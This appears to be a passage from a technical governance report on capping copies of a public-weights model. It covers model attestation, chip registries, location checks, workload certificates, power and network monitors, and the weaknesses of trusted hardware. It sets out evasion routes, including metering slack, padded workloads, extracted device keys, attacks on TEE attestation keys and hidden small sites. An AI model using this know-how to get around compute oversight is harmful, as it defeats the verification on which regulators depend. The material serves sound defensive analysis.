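1. After every 100 tokens by default, a timer in the protected area requests a check of a few randomly chosen layers.
2. The system copies those layers into the protected area.
3. The program feeds them the secret inputs and decodes the signature.
4. If every bit is correct, the model continues. A single wrong bit stops it and resets the device.

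Zhang and colleagues tested versions of Llama 3, Qwen3 and Phi-4 with 1 to 15 billion parameters, each parameter compressed to 4 or 8 bits. They ran the checks on an eight-core Arm processor with 16 gigabytes of memory and Android 13. The program read the watermark correctly in all 12 combinations of model and compression. Models without a watermark matched 55% to 81% of the bits, and none of their layers passed the check.

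The checks added 9.3% to the time per token and 7.3% to energy use for 4-bit models, and 8.3% and 7.0% for 8-bit models. Running the whole model inside the protected area added 473% to the time per token for 4-bit models and 626% for 8-bit models. The watermark lowered accuracy on standard tests by less than 0.2% on average.

The experiments also illustrate the recognition problem. When Zhang and colleagues fine-tuned all the layers of an 8-billion-parameter Llama model, every layer failed the check. When they fine-tuned only four of its 32 layers, those four failed. A check that samples four layers at random misses all four altered layers 57% of the time, but ten such checks all miss them only about 0.4% of the time. By the same calculation, a model with just one altered layer would pass ten checks 26% of the time. The watermark therefore works as a strict list of permitted models, and blocks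 harmless fine-tuning along with everything else.

AttestLLM stops a device from running unauthorised models, but it doesn't keep a model off unauthorised devices, which a limit on copies would require. Someone could copy the watermarked model to an ordinary computer and run it there, because that computer doesn't check for watermarks. The system also doesn't count copies or report to a registry.

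Zhang and colleagues' watermark check could become part of a copy limit if every suitable chip required a watermark and an authority prepared a separately marked version of the model for each authorised chip. However, they assume that the device's operating system is trustworthy and tells the checking program which memory holds the model. That may be reasonable for a phone in a reseller's hands, but a data centre's operator controls the operating system. The trillion-parameter model is also 67 times the size of the largest model they tested, and it runs on eight AI chips instead of one general-purpose processor.

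### Limits on linking chips

Another restriction limits how many chips can work together, which doesn't require inspecting the model. O'Gara and colleagues describe a fixed pod, in which a chip exchanges data at high speed only with a set group of others, and an adjustable cap, which lets authorised parties change the permitted number later. Chips could enforce either limit by encrypting everything they send and getting decryption keys only for permitted partners. Petrie and Aarne estimate that encrypting all of an H100's NVLink traffic would take computation equal to about 3% of the chip's capacity.

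These limits target large training runs, which need thousands of chips in constant communication. Scher and Thiergart give the example of 128 chips with fast links to one another and a very slow connection to the outside. They chose this arrangement because it still lets the chips generate text efficiently.

In the running example, a group of 128 chips holds 16 copies of the trillion-parameter model. If each copy produces 10,000 tokens a second at about 4 bytes per token, their combined output is 640 kilobytes a second, which an ordinary home internet connection could carry. In training, however, the group would repeatedly have to exchange corrections to the weights with other groups. At 2 bytes per parameter, a full set of corrections is 2 terabytes, which would take 36 days to send at 640 kilobytes a second.

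O'Gara and colleagues list several ways around the limits. An operator could send data through the host processors instead of the direct links, or tamper with a few chips and use them as bridges between groups. Newer training methods also need less communication. An operator who only wants to run copies needs none of these workarounds, because separate copies don't need to communicate with each other.

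A permitted group of 256 chips holds 32 copies. An operator with 10,000 chips could form 39 such groups, with 16 chips left over, and still run 1,250 copies, as many as without the limit. The limit would block every copy only if it were smaller than the number of chips one copy needs. A limit of two chips would leave 384 gigabytes of memory, too little even for the 4-bit version, but it would also block every other model of that size.

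### Limiting one model or all computation

Of these designs, only the permitted list can be adapted to cap the number of copies of one named model whose weights are already public. Each signature would have to specify the chips as well as the model, much as an operating licence does. An authority could then approve the trillion-parameter model on 800 particular chips, enough for 100 copies. Compressing the weights wouldn't allow more copies, because the compressed file would need its own approval. If a model were small enough to fit on a chip several times over, the signed program would also have to block a second copy on the same chip.

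| Design | What it limits | Effect on copies of a public trillion-parameter model |
|---|---|---|
| Operating licences | How many chips work, and for how long | 800 licensed chips hold 100 copies at 8 bits, or 200 at 4 bits |
| List of forbidden models | Exact files | None once someone changes a number |
| List of permitted models | Which models run | No copies, or any number if the model is approved |
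| Permitted list that names chips | Which models run on which chips | Capped at the number approved |
| AttestLLM | Which models run on a manufacturer's devices | Unmarked copies fail on those devices only |
| Limits on linking chips | The size of each connected group | None unless the limit is smaller than one copy |

The cap on a named model works only if every chip that could run the model enforces the list and none has a licence for general computing. Operating licences are much simpler to enforce, since the chip only has to count its cycles and check a signature. For weights that are already public, an authority could probably limit total computation years before it could limit one model, without having to decide what every user may run.

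## Finding copies that were never declared

The chips in today's data centres run whatever their owners load, so an inspector looking for hidden copies can't rely on the hardware to block them. But every copy occupies chips for as long as it runs, and one copy of the trillion-parameter model needs eight. If an inspector can account for all the chips and all the hours they worked, no chip time is left for another copy. *Verifying International Agreements on AI* (Baker, Kulp and colleagues, 2025) focuses on accounting for chips because electricity has too many other uses, and stored data and algorithms take up too little space.

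The accounting has four steps:

1. List the chips, with their owners and locations.
2. Have each chip sign a record of the work it did.
3. Compare the declared work with measurements of how much the chips were used.
4. Investigate any difference.

Over 30 days, an operator with 10,000 chips has 7.2 million chip-hours. The licensee in the earlier example declares 100 copies on 800 chips, which accounts for 576,000 of those chip-hours. It has to explain the remaining 6.6 million with other declared jobs or evidence that the chips were idle.

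Baker and colleagues treat undeclared data centres and undeclared work at known data centres as separate problems. A cheating operator will choose whichever is easier to hide, so strict checks at known sites achieve little if the operator can run the copies elsewhere.

### Listing the chips

A chip registry lists hardware, unlike the registry of running copies described in the earlier sections. Each entry needs at least the chip's device key, owner, address and status (in service, under repair or scrapped). The manufacturer can create the entry when it sells the chip, and owners can report every later move. Baker and colleagues suggest checking the entries by following random samples of chips from manufacture to destruction, using video cameras and hard-to-fake identifiers.

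They would consider exempting people who own only a few chips. This would spare small businesses and universities, but if the limit were 100 chips, each exempt owner could run 12 unrecorded copies of the trillion-parameter model.

New chips are easier to register than old ones because few companies make them. Koopmanschap and Barten (2026), in *How to Catch a GPU*, note that TSMC dominates the advanced packaging these chips need and only three companies make the high-speed memory. For chips already sold, they use estimates from the research organisation Epoch AI, which traced 15.7 million of 20.2 million advanced AI chips to the companies that own them. They expect that further work could trace many of the rest, leaving about a million. At eight chips per copy, that would be enough for 125,000 copies, although the chips probably belong to many owners and some have too little memory.

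Scher and Thiergart prefer tracking chips to searching for secret data centres, which may be hard to detect. They would still monitor both.

### Checking where a chip is

An owner may sell or move a chip without updating its registry entry. Location attestation can test for this remotely. A server at a known place sends the chip a nonce, the chip signs it with its device key, and the server times the reply. No signal travels faster than light, which covers about 300 kilometres in a millisecond. A reply within 2 milliseconds therefore means the chip is at most 300 kilometres away, and servers in several places can narrow the area further. A slow reply is only weak evidence that the chip is farther away, because a busy network can also cause one.

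Suppose a data centre buys 800 chips and secretly ships them abroad. Servers near the declared address stop receiving fast replies from those chips' device keys. The authority then knows which chips to ask about and who bought them, but not necessarily where they went. O'Gara and colleagues expect the method to also help honest owners, who could cheaply show that they still have their chips and so comply with export controls.

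Scher and Thiergart describe two advantages of the method over inspections: nobody has to visit the chips, and it can reveal only their general location. But it needs new chips or an extra processor beside existing ones. It also fails if someone extracts a chip's key, because another computer near the declared address can then reply in the chip's place. A data centre kept off the internet can't reply to distant servers, so it would need a timing server on site or a visit from inspectors.

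Location attestation does not show what a chip is running, so a chip at its registered address could still hold part of a hidden copy. *Open Problems in Technical AI Governance* (Reuel, Bucknall et al., 2025) lists verifying chip locations and verifying workloads as separate unsolved problems.

### Certificates for each job

A workload certificate is a signed record of the code, model and data behind a result. Baker and colleagues outline a design that relies on secure boot to keep approved system software running on every AI chip and host processor. That software handles each job as follows:

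1. The operator declares whether the job is training or inference (running a finished model), and which memory locations or data packets hold the weights, the training data and the users' data. The operator doesn't have to declare the code separately, because the software can see it when the operator loads it.
2. The software compares the declaration with the code and with the data moving through the chips.
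3. It checks that the job follows the rules, for example that the model has passed a required safety test.
4. The chip signs the certificate. If the software hasn't done the checks itself, it can log the data so that the inspector can run them later in a protected environment.

To help count copies, a certificate would also have to include the hash of the weights, the device keys of the chips involved, and the start and end times. The inspector wouldn't need a list of forbidden models, because any model missing from the operator's declaration would be a discrepancy.

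The software can tell training from inference by how data moves. During training, chips repeatedly combine their corrections to the weights, and the main product is a new set of weights. During inference, the weights stay the same and the chips produce text or other answers. Looking only at what leaves the cluster isn't enough, because an operator could disguise new weights as ordinary output.

Many training runs generate text to train on, so they include long periods of inference. An operator could declare a hidden service's inference as part of such a run. To rule this out, the inspector would have to confirm that the text was used for training and not sent to outside users.

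An operator could also let the chips make honest certificates and then delete the inconvenient ones. Baker and colleagues suggest several ways to notice this:

- **A protected count.** If a chip has counted 412 certificates and the operator hands over 409, three are missing.
- **Protected memory.** The chip keeps the certificates in memory and stays switched on until the inspector has collected them.
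- **Chip-hours.** Each certificate includes the computing time used. If the total falls short of the time the chips are known to have worked, some jobs are missing.
- **Licences.** A chip loses some of its functions unless it receives confirmation that its certificates have arrived.

Another way to evade detection is to mix chips that make certificates with altered chips that don't. To counter this, each unaltered chip can require the others in its group to prove that they run the approved software, and the host processor can record every chip in the certificate. If the certificate includes a device key that isn't in the chip registry, the inspector has found an unregistered chip.

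Baker and colleagues say that only a limited version of workload certificates exists so far. Nobody has yet worked out how to identify weights and data that an operator has deliberately disguised. The design also assumes that nobody can forge a chip's signature.

### How many chips to check

An inspector doesn't have to examine every chip. Suppose the operator runs hidden copies on 1% of its 10,000 registered chips. Those 100 chips can hold 12 copies. Each time the inspector picks a registered chip at random, there is a 99% chance of missing them. The chance of finding at least one hidden copy in n checks is:

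1 − 0.99ⁿ

The chance of finding a hidden copy reaches 95% after 299 checks, or 294 if the inspector never picks the same chip twice. These figures assume that checking a chip always reveals any hidden copy on it, and that the operator gets no warning that would let it shut the copy down just before the check. The table shows the number of checks needed under other assumptions.

| Situation | Chance that one check finds a hidden copy | Checks needed for a 95% chance |
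|---|---|---|
| Hidden copies on 100 of 10,000 chips | 1% | 299 |
| The same, but a check recognises them only half the time | 0.5% | 598 |
| The same, but the copies run only a quarter of the time | 0.25% | 1,197 |
| One hidden copy, on eight chips | 0.08% | 3,744 |
| Hidden copies only on chips missing from the registry | 0 | No number is enough |

The last row describes a limit of every check that starts from the registry. If the operator owns 10,200 chips but registers only 10,000, the other 200 can hold 25 copies, and the inspector could check every registered chip and find nothing wrong.

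To find the other 200, the inspector has to start from the physical chips, and can pick some at random in the data centre and look up each one in the registry. If the 200 are there too, mixed in with the registered chips, 152 checks give a 95% chance of picking at least one of them. If they are in another building, the inspector needs other evidence, such as sales records.

### How much a meter can miss

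Comparing declared chip-hours with measured ones covers all the chips at once, but the comparison is only as accurate as the meter. If metering errs by 2%, an operator with 10,000 chips can hide the work of 200, which is enough to run 25 copies of the trillion-parameter model all month.

If every chip had its own meter with an independent random error of 2%, most of the errors would cancel out and the total would typically be wrong by only about two chips. An error shared by all the meters, such as a bad calibration or a wrong estimate of how much power a job needs, wouldn't cancel out. Random checks are a useful addition to the meters because 149 of them would have a 95% chance of finding at least one of the 200 chips.

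The operator can also hide undeclared work by exaggerating its declared work. Baker and colleagues list several ways to do this. The operator could claim to have run the same job more often than it did, declare calculations it never ran, or declare inference whose answers take little compute to predict. An inspector can look for duplicate jobs, examine the code and ask for intermediate results. Baker and colleagues consider code padded with unnecessary calculations the hardest of these tricks to counter.

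### Monitors on the network

An inspector who relies on certificates and on-chip meters has to trust the chip being checked. Baker and colleagues therefore add two kinds of separate device, network monitors and power sensors, which both sides can inspect before installation.

*Fingerprinting All AI Cluster I/O Without Mutually Trusted Processors* (2026) proposes a monitor at the boundary of the data centre that hashes and timestamps all traffic going in and out. The inspector can later ask the operator to show which declared jobs produced particular traffic. The log can consist of hashes, so it needn't contain users' conversations.

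Monitoring traffic across the boundary could reveal hidden inference, because a copy that serves outside users has to send its answers out. Text traffic is manageable. If all 10,000 chips ran the model as 1,250 copies, each producing 10,000 tokens a second, they would send about 50 megabytes a second in total. But a hidden copy that does research or writes software for the operator may send out very little, and the operator could carry the results out on a disk.

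Monitors inside the data centre could record more but would be much harder to build. Baker and colleagues put the traffic between AI chips at terabytes a second and between servers at about 100 gigabytes a second. Even the slower rate would fill a 1-terabyte drive in ten seconds, so the monitor would have to keep random samples. Like FlexHEG's network controller, monitors between servers would miss the traffic inside an eight-chip copy. Tapping those internal links would require redesigning proprietary hardware. There is also no complete method yet for working out from the recorded data which jobs the chips ran.

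Baker and colleagues also mention a test that could help with chips declared idle. The inspector sends enough random data to fill a server's memory and checks that the server can return it. In the running example, random data filling more than 1,036 of a server's 1,536 gigabytes would leave too little room even for the 4-bit version of the model. The server would have to return the data faster than it could fetch it from a disk or another machine. Even then, the operator could remove the copy before the test and reload it afterwards.

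### Power sensors

A working chip draws more power than an idle one, and a sensor can measure this without help from the operator's software. Baker and colleagues would look for three signs of hidden work: declared jobs that take longer than they should, chips that use more power than those jobs require, and an unexpected pattern in power use.

*Verifying Declared AI Workloads from GPU Supply Current* (Kimpson, 2026) tested whether a chip's supply current can reveal undeclared work, using one NVIDIA H200. A sensor clamped to the chip's power supply recorded 23.4 hours of activity, and all the AI jobs used a small model with 168 million parameters. A program learned only the patterns of declared activity (reading prompts, generating text and standing idle), then flagged anything that looked different.

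The program flagged at least 99.9% of the five-second intervals that contained secret training, including training disguised in five ways. When it ran continuously, it caught all 188 episodes of training hidden between stretches of declared inference, with a median delay of 3 seconds. Kimpson did not test an operator who adjusts the disguise to evade detection.

These results don't apply to hidden copies, because the undeclared AI work in the experiment was always training. The monitor accepts text generation as declared activity, so it would probably accept text generation by an undeclared model too. An inspector who knew which chips should be idle, and when, could still use power measurements to look for text generation on them. When the reference recordings contained text generation but no idle time, the monitor signalled an alarm for 99.97% of the chip's idle time, so the two patterns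 are easy to tell apart, at least for this model and chip.

The operator can undermine the method by running training while the inspector records the reference. When training made up about 5% of the recordings used to set the alarm threshold, the monitor stopped detecting one disguised training run altogether. It raised no extra alarms on declared activity, so an inspector would have had no warning. Kimpson recommends supervising the recordings and regularly testing the monitor with undeclared work that closely resembles declared work.

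*Detecting AI Training in Datacentre Power* (Kimpson, Baker and Graham, 2026) found that a power meter outside the chips could detect training hidden in work declared as inference across a data centre. The study used simulated measurements and again looked for training, not extra copies.

### Inspectors, staff and intelligence agencies

Inspectors first need to know which building to visit. They can then count chips, install cameras and compare device keys with the registry. Baker and colleagues also suggest checking the building's plans during construction, as nuclear inspectors do, to make sure it has no hidden rooms. Scher and Thiergart note that physical inspections could begin immediately, whereas most technical methods need years of development.

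Employees may know about hidden copies that no sensor can detect. Baker and colleagues propose protected channels for whistleblowers, possibly with rewards, and regular interviews in which employees would have to lie consistently to conceal a violation. These methods work best when many people must take part. The published contributor lists have 287 names for GPT-4 and 1,254 for Google's Gemini, but starting extra copies of a finished model takes far fewer people. Baker and colleagues doubt that staff reports would reliably reveal a small deployment.

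Intelligence agencies can work without the operator's cooperation. They can intercept communications, recruit informants or break into computers, and may find a site that its owner never declared. However, other governments may struggle to verify the evidence, because agencies rarely want to reveal their sources.

The methods compare as follows for hidden inference:

| Method | At a declared data centre | At a small undeclared site |
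|---|---|---|
| Network monitor at the boundary | Could reveal copies that serve outside users | No monitor installed |
| Power sensors | Could reveal copies on chips declared idle | No sensors installed |
| Inspections | Could find unregistered chips and undeclared models | Only after a tip about where to look |
| Staff reports and interviews | Possible, but few people need to know | Possible, but few people need to know |
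| Intelligence | Possible | Possible, with uncertain reliability |
| Satellite images | Show the building but not what the chips run | Unlikely to identify the site |

### Many small sites

A large data centre is hard to conceal because it has to get rid of so much heat. Koopmanschap and Barten estimate that satellites can reliably find sites that use more than 10 megawatts, enough for about 10,000 NVIDIA H100s. Such a site usually has rows of large cooling towers, which look out of place beside a fairly small building.

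Detection becomes much harder below that size. A site with 1,000 H100s can use the same kind of cooling equipment as a hospital or supermarket. A site with 100 H100s fits into a 12-metre container, with ordinary air-conditioning units outside. In one test that Koopmanschap and Barten cite, a program that recognises data centres found every site above 10 megawatts but missed all four below it.

Electricity records also can't reliably identify undeclared AI sites. A site with 100 H100s draws about 100 kilowatts, as do millions of ordinary businesses. Even a constant load of 10 megawatts could belong to a cryptocurrency mine or a factory.

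If each chip in the running example counts as one H100, these sites could hold 1,250, 125 and 12 copies of the trillion-parameter model. Newer chips use more power, so the real numbers would be lower, but the comparison between sites still holds. An operator with 100 containers could run 1,200 copies, almost as many as one large data centre could hold. Unlike in a training run, the containers wouldn't need fast connections to one another.

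*Verifying Restrictions on Frontier AI Research* (2026) reaches a similar conclusion about checking what AI models are used for. Inference needs relatively few chips, so inspectors could be highly confident only if they monitored virtually every relevant cluster. Baker and colleagues more modestly focus on thousands of chips working for several months, and accept that their methods may miss smaller deployments.

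The 10,000-chip figure is uncertain. Koopmanschap and Barten note that it rests on a single public analysis, and that intelligence agencies may be able to find smaller sites. But the figure is for a site that nobody is trying to hide. Koopmanschap and Barten think a determined government might hide 10,000 chips or even 100,000, though the larger number would be difficult.

Scher and Thiergart suggest narrowing the search by keeping a model's weights inside one data centre, which the developer would secure strongly and inspectors would monitor closely. An undeclared site would then have no copy of the weights to run. This doesn't help if the weights are already public or stolen.

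### When an alarm is false

A false alarm is a discrepancy with an innocent explanation. A technician may have replaced a broken chip without updating the registry. A job may have crashed and run twice, or a software update may have changed a hash. Network congestion can make a chip seem to have moved.

Kimpson compares an alarm to an anomaly in nuclear inspections, which starts an inquiry but doesn't establish a violation. Kimpson's detector only shows that the activity doesn't match the declaration, so it can't distinguish secret training from an undeclared but harmless calculation.

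Even a low rate of false alarms can create a lot of work. Suppose a random check wrongly flags 1% of honest chips. In 299 checks of an operator with 100 hidden chips, the inspector would expect about three real discoveries and three false alarms. An honest operator would also get about three false alarms. Kimpson's continuous monitor raised one alarm in 8.8 hours of declared activity on one chip. At that rate, 10,000 chips would produce more than 1,100 alarms an hour, so software would have to resolve almost all of them.

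The inspector can start with the least intrusive checks, most of which don't require access to the weights:

1. **Ask for an explanation.** The operator provides repair records, job logs or the missing certificate.
2. **Compare hashes.** The chip signs a hash of the weights it has loaded, and the inspector compares it with the declared one. This works only if the inspector trusts the chip.
3. **Repeat some of the work.** The operator loads the declared model and a sample of past requests onto a separate, secure group of computers. The inspector supplies those computers, while the operator controls everything that leaves the room. The computers run the requests again and report only whether the answers match.
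4. **Increase the pressure.** If the discrepancy remains, the inspector can demand a closer investigation, then a temporary shutdown of the chips concerned. Baker and colleagues put partial penalties at the end of this sequence.

Rerunning a job can also reveal whether an operator exaggerated its computing time. If the operator reports 60 minutes but the rerun takes only 40 on equivalent chips, the operator has to explain the other 20. Baker and colleagues think operators could control the small random differences between runs of the same model without too much overhead, so that the outputs can be compared.

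A pass or fail result contains one bit of information and the weights of the trillion-parameter model contain 8 trillion, so even a thousand such tests would reveal almost nothing about the weights. The operator also has to store users' requests in case an inspector wants to repeat the work, which is a separate concern.

If the chips belong to a cloud company, the inspector also has to find out whether the company or one of its customers ran the hidden copy. Baker and colleagues suggest requiring cloud companies to report violations on their own machines. A company that reported the copy promptly would direct suspicion toward the customer, and one that failed to report it could share the blame.

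## What the hardware must guarantee

An inspector who compares a signed hash with a declaration must trust the chip that signed the hash. A developer who sends a decryption key to an attested server must also trust that server's chips. This trust depends on six assumptions.

| Assumption | What fails if it is false |
|---|---|
| Nobody can extract a device key | An ordinary computer can sign reports as that chip, and so claim a place in the registry or ask for the weights |
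| The firmware is genuine | A real chip signs false measurements, which look the same as true ones |
| Memory and the links between chips are protected | The operator can copy the weights while every report stays accurate |
| Nobody can reset the clock or counters | Expired leases and used licences work again, and meters record too little work |
| The manufacturer has added no hidden access | Anyone who knows of the access can break the other guarantees, possibly on every chip of that design |
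| The verifier is independent | The verifier can approve extra copies, however good the chips are |

One failure can cause another. For example, someone who can read protected memory may find signing keys there and then be able to sign attestations without the chip.

Outsiders can't easily check some of these assumptions. NVIDIA burns a private key into the fuses of each H100 and says it destroys all other copies during manufacture, but a developer or government has to trust that claim. O'Gara and colleagues prefer keys that the chip generates itself.

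Protecting the key is also not enough. O'Gara and colleagues point out that a secure signing component will sign whatever data reaches it. If someone alters a meter's reading on its way to that component, the component will produce a valid signature for a false reading.

A copy-limiting scheme would also need a meter, separate from the chip's existing performance counters, that only the trusted part of the chip can read. Those counters track operations and memory transfers, but users can reset them. NVIDIA also turns them off in the H100's protected mode, because they could reveal what the chip is working on.

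Counters must also keep their values when the power goes off. O'Gara and colleagues suggest saving the value to flash memory every hour or so, with a capacitor that stores enough energy for a last save if the power fails. For numbers that rarely change, such as the count of licences used, the chip could permanently burn one fuse each time the number changes. A clock needs protection against changes in temperature and power supply, which could make it run fast or slow.

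### Who the protection is meant to stop

Companies developed commercial TEEs mainly for customers who rent machines in someone else's data centre. These customers worry about other tenants, intruders and the cloud company's software. The cloud company guards the building and has little reason to attack its customers' data.

In a copy-limiting scheme, the chip's owner may be the adversary. A licensee that wants extra copies has the server in its own building, controls the operating system and can work on the hardware for years. O'Gara and colleagues write that the physical security of current TEEs was not designed for untrusted operators who work without inspections.

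One classification divides adversaries by how much they will spend and whether they mind getting caught. A minimally adversarial operator spends little and is very averse to discovery, which probably describes most licensees who could lose a contract. A covertly adversarial operator spends heavily but wants to stay hidden, like a government cheating on a treaty it publicly supports. An openly adversarial operator spends heavily and doesn't care who finds out. A seal that shows when it has been opened may deter the first two, but it won't stop the third from breaking it.

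How much protection the hardware must provide also depends on the value of what it protects. The Confidential Computing Consortium, an industry group that Pattern Labs and Anthropic quote, aims to make access by a machine's owner "not an economically or logically viable attack". That may be a reasonable standard for a customer database. But frontier developers each spend hundreds of millions of dollars or more, according to O'Gara and colleagues, so a thief could justify a far more expensive attack on their weights.

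### What the makers promise about physical access

According to Intel's own notice, its memory encryption gives limited confidentiality against attackers with physical access, and no protection against altered or replayed data. Intel accepts that such attackers can target SGX's attestation keys. Some newer Xeon processors have an optional integrity mode that adds protection against one kind of alteration.

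Intel also advises anyone relying on a TEE to find out how well the particular machine is physically protected. The owner can help by using certificates to show which machines it controls. This is useful to a customer who trusts a cloud company's guards, but if the owner is the suspect, the certificates only identify the suspect's machines.

AMD, which makes the other widely used server processors, excludes physical attacks from the scope of SEV-SNP, its TEE for virtual machines. AMD's *SEV-SNP Physical Memory Aliasing* acknowledges that a privileged attacker with access to the motherboard could compromise the confidentiality and integrity of a protected machine, and that AMD plans no mitigation.

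NVIDIA goes further in its paper on the H100. It covers "basic physical attacks", though not "sophisticated" ones, and promises that eavesdropping on the connections to the GPU and to the server's memory won't reveal data or code. But it leaves the protection of the server's memory to the processor's maker, Intel or AMD, and neither company makes the same promise.

The gap is becoming commercially important. NVIDIA now publishes a guide, updated in June 2026, to deploying proprietary models on machines that customers host themselves, including a procedure for attestation and key release. That setup is close to the licensing arrangement in this scheme, where the licensee has the hardware.

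### Failures in 2025 and 2026

Published research has since broken several of these guarantees:

- In autumn 2025, two teams with physical access broke the memory protection of SGX on an older generation of Intel servers, and Intel declined to list the problem as a vulnerability because it considers such attacks out of scope.
- In October 2025, a team extracted secrets from the TEEs of newer Intel and AMD servers, using equipment that cost less than $1,000 according to The Hacker News' *New TEE.Fail Side-Channel Attack Extracts Secrets from Intel and AMD* (2025). Intel's *TEE.fail* (2025) leaves the company's position unchanged, and AMD's *Compromising Trusted Execution Environments through DDR5 Memory Bus Interposition* (2025) announces no mitigation.
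- In April 2026, AMD's *SEV-SNP Routing Misconfiguration* (2026) disclosed that an attacker with administrator rights could compromise the integrity of protected machines on some products, and listed firmware fixes.
- Also in April 2026, Intel's *TDXRay* (2026) responded to a finding that a malicious cloud host could infer sensitive data from protected virtual machines, and referred developers to its guidance on writing resistant software.
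- In August 2026, AMD's *SEV Firmware Arbitrary Code Execution* (2026) reported that someone with physical access might be able to run their own code on the security processor, and offered fixes although the attack lies outside the company's threat model.

The October 2025 result matters most for limiting copies. SecurityWeek reports that the stolen secrets included attestation keys, and that an attacker could use them to compromise NVIDIA's GPU protection as well. So a flaw in the host processor can expose a model even if nobody has tampered with the AI chips.

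The companies argue that they never promised protection against physical attacks. The security specialist Schneier (2025), in *New Attacks Against Secure Enclaves*, replies that physical access is exactly what enclaves are supposed to protect against. Intel did publish the limits of its memory encryption in 2021, and a tenant in a well-guarded data centre may have little to fear. But Schneier's objection holds for a model on a licensee's own server. The October attack also requires control of the operating system, which an outsider would struggle to get but the server's owner already has.

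Some side-channel attacks don't need such access to the hardware. These attacks infer secret data from indirect clues, such as timing or power use. AMD's *TDXRay* classes the techniques in the April study as known and out of scope, and recommends constant-time algorithms, whose timing doesn't depend on the secret. AMD's *SNPeek* responds similarly to another study, but adds that newer processors have features that help.

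A leak that gives clues to the key for the weights could remove the limit on copies entirely, while a leak about a user's question violates privacy but does not affect the number of copies. The key service's client and the loader therefore need to be written most carefully. Both are small enough for developers to rewrite, but rewriting all the software that serves a large model would be much harder.

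### One leaked key

The consequences of a leaked device key differ greatly between a registry that counts copies and a key service that releases weights.

Suppose a registry allows one lease per device, and an operator extracts one device's key. An ordinary computer can then impersonate that device and hold its lease. If the real device also requests a lease, the registry detects the duplicate key and can refuse. The extracted key therefore makes at most one place in the count false, which is a 1% error under a cap of 100 copies, and the registry can correct it by cancelling the key.

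If a key service trusts the same device, the ordinary computer can present a convincing report that it is running an approved loader, while the genuine AI chips supply any GPU reports the service requires. The computer then receives the key and decrypts the weights. Because it has no enclave, the operator can save the decrypted weights to disk, and every later limit on that model fails unless the chips themselves block unlicensed models.

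The number of trusted devices makes this worse. Imagine a developer whose key service trusts 10,000 devices across all its licensees, each with a 1-in-10,000 chance of leaking its key in a year. On average one key leaks, so a registry's count would typically be wrong by about one place. But the chance that at least one key leaks, and the weights with it, is:

1 − (1 − 1/10,000)^10,000 ≈ 63%

This calculation treats the leaks as independent accidents. But a licensee who wants the weights can choose a device and work on it, so the risk depends on whether any extraction method works on that model of processor. The October result suggests that one worked on several generations of server processors.

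Counting schemes lose accuracy more gradually. To hide a copy from an inspector who relies on signed certificates, an operator needs false certificates for all eight chips that the copy runs on, so hiding 25 copies means extracting 200 keys. That takes more time, equipment and staff who might talk, and other checks may reveal the copies anyway.

The developer can reduce the number of devices that could leak the weights. It could release keys only to servers in buildings that a third party guards, which follows Intel's advice to consider physical protection. It could also use AI chips that decrypt the weights themselves, so that the host processor never handles the key. That would remove the weakness that the October attack exposed, but a key leaked from the AI chip would then have the same effect.

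A leak of the manufacturer's signing key would be far more serious. Whoever held it could issue certificates for any number of chips that don't exist. A registry that checks chips against its own list of device keys would still reject these fakes, but a key service that accepts any chip with a valid certificate would give the weights to all of them.

### Revocation

After a failure, a verifier can stop accepting a device key or a firmware version. Refusing old firmware works when the maker has fixed the flaw and the fix shows up in attestation. AMD's notice of April 2026 lists the version numbers a verifier should see on repaired machines. AMD had released the fixes for its main server processors in November and December 2025, so operators had about four months to install them before the public learned of the flaw.

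In their replies to the October 2025 attack, Intel and AMD offer no repaired version that a developer could require. To exclude every affected Intel machine, a developer would have to refuse the three generations of server processors that Intel names (fourth-generation Xeon, fifth-generation Xeon and Xeon 6). Many honest licensees would lose their service, and some might have no other hardware that the key service accepts.

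Refusing individual keys does less damage but requires knowing which keys have leaked. A registry may show that one key is being used in two places, but not if the operator disconnects the real chip before using its key elsewhere. A covert operator also won't report the theft. Location checks might detect a key used in the wrong country, but not one used in another room of the same building.

Revocation data also has to reach the verifier. NVIDIA's online service can check GPU certificates against a current revocation list. For machines isolated from the internet, NVIDIA offers local checks but warns that the revocation data may be out of date. A developer can avoid relying on outdated data by running the verifier outside the isolated site and carrying reports to it by hand, though each copy will then start more slowly.

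Revocation works well as a repair for a registry, but for a key service it only prevents further thefts, because even immediate revocation can't recover weights that have already leaked.

### Sealed enclosures

Physical protection can start with the chip, the server or the whole rack. O'Gara and colleagues distinguish several strengths:

- Tamper-evident protection shows an inspector that someone has interfered.
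- Tamper-resistant protection raises the cost beyond the budget of some attackers.
- Tamper-responding protection reacts to an attack, for example by erasing keys.
- Tamper-proof protection would defeat every relevant attacker, which may be impossible to guarantee.

An enclosure that responds to tampering needs sensors to detect it. One design surrounds the hardware with a mesh that detects intrusion, and another fills the enclosure with radio waves and monitors changes in how they travel. When the sensors detect a breach, the device can erase the key it needs to start up. Some hardware security modules, which banks and others use to guard cryptographic keys, already do this.

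Erasing a chip's device key prevents the chip from obtaining encrypted weights, but it may still run an unencrypted model. To prevent that, the response has to disable the chip itself. O'Gara and colleagues discuss burning fuses that hold essential settings and several ways to destroy the silicon.

The sensors also need power, even while the chip is being shipped or stored. A battery inside the enclosure could supply it. Alternatively, the device could derive its encryption key from tiny manufacturing variations in the enclosure. Opening the enclosure changes those variations, so the device can no longer produce the key, even if the power was off at the time.

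AI servers are harder to seal against tampering than the smart cards and other low-power chips that much of the research concerns. An AI chip uses hundreds of watts, and its enclosure has to let the heat out without leaving an opening for an attacker. Technicians also can't reach a sealed chip to repair it, so if an operator seals eight chips together, one broken chip may put the whole server out of use.

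False alarms could be expensive. Suppose an operator seals its 10,000 chips in 1,250 enclosures, and each enclosure triggers by mistake once every ten years on average. That makes 125 false alarms a year. If each one permanently disables eight chips, the operator loses 1,000 chips, or a tenth of its hardware, every year. Erasing a replaceable key would cost much less, but a trusted person would have to visit the server and install a new one.

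O'Gara and colleagues reported in 2025 that nobody had extensively tested existing tamper protection on high-performance AI chips. They suggested starting with reprogrammable chips if AI chipmakers won't cooperate. Such tests could show whether the tamper sensors work, but not how the heat and dense packaging of a current AI server would affect them.

RAND's two highest security levels for model weights, as summarised by Pattern Labs and Anthropic, call for a TEE with protection against physical attacks. Intel and AMD exclude those attacks from their threat models, so a developer who wants to meet either level on their processors has to add physical protection with guards, enclosures or both.

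### Hidden access and open designs

An enclosure does not help if the chip arrives with a hidden weakness. The manufacturer might have put it there, perhaps on a government's orders. Pattern Labs and Anthropic also consider an intruder who changes the maker's source code or swaps hardware on its way to the data centre. Baker and colleagues list untrusted suppliers among the severe security challenges facing any scheme built into AI chips.

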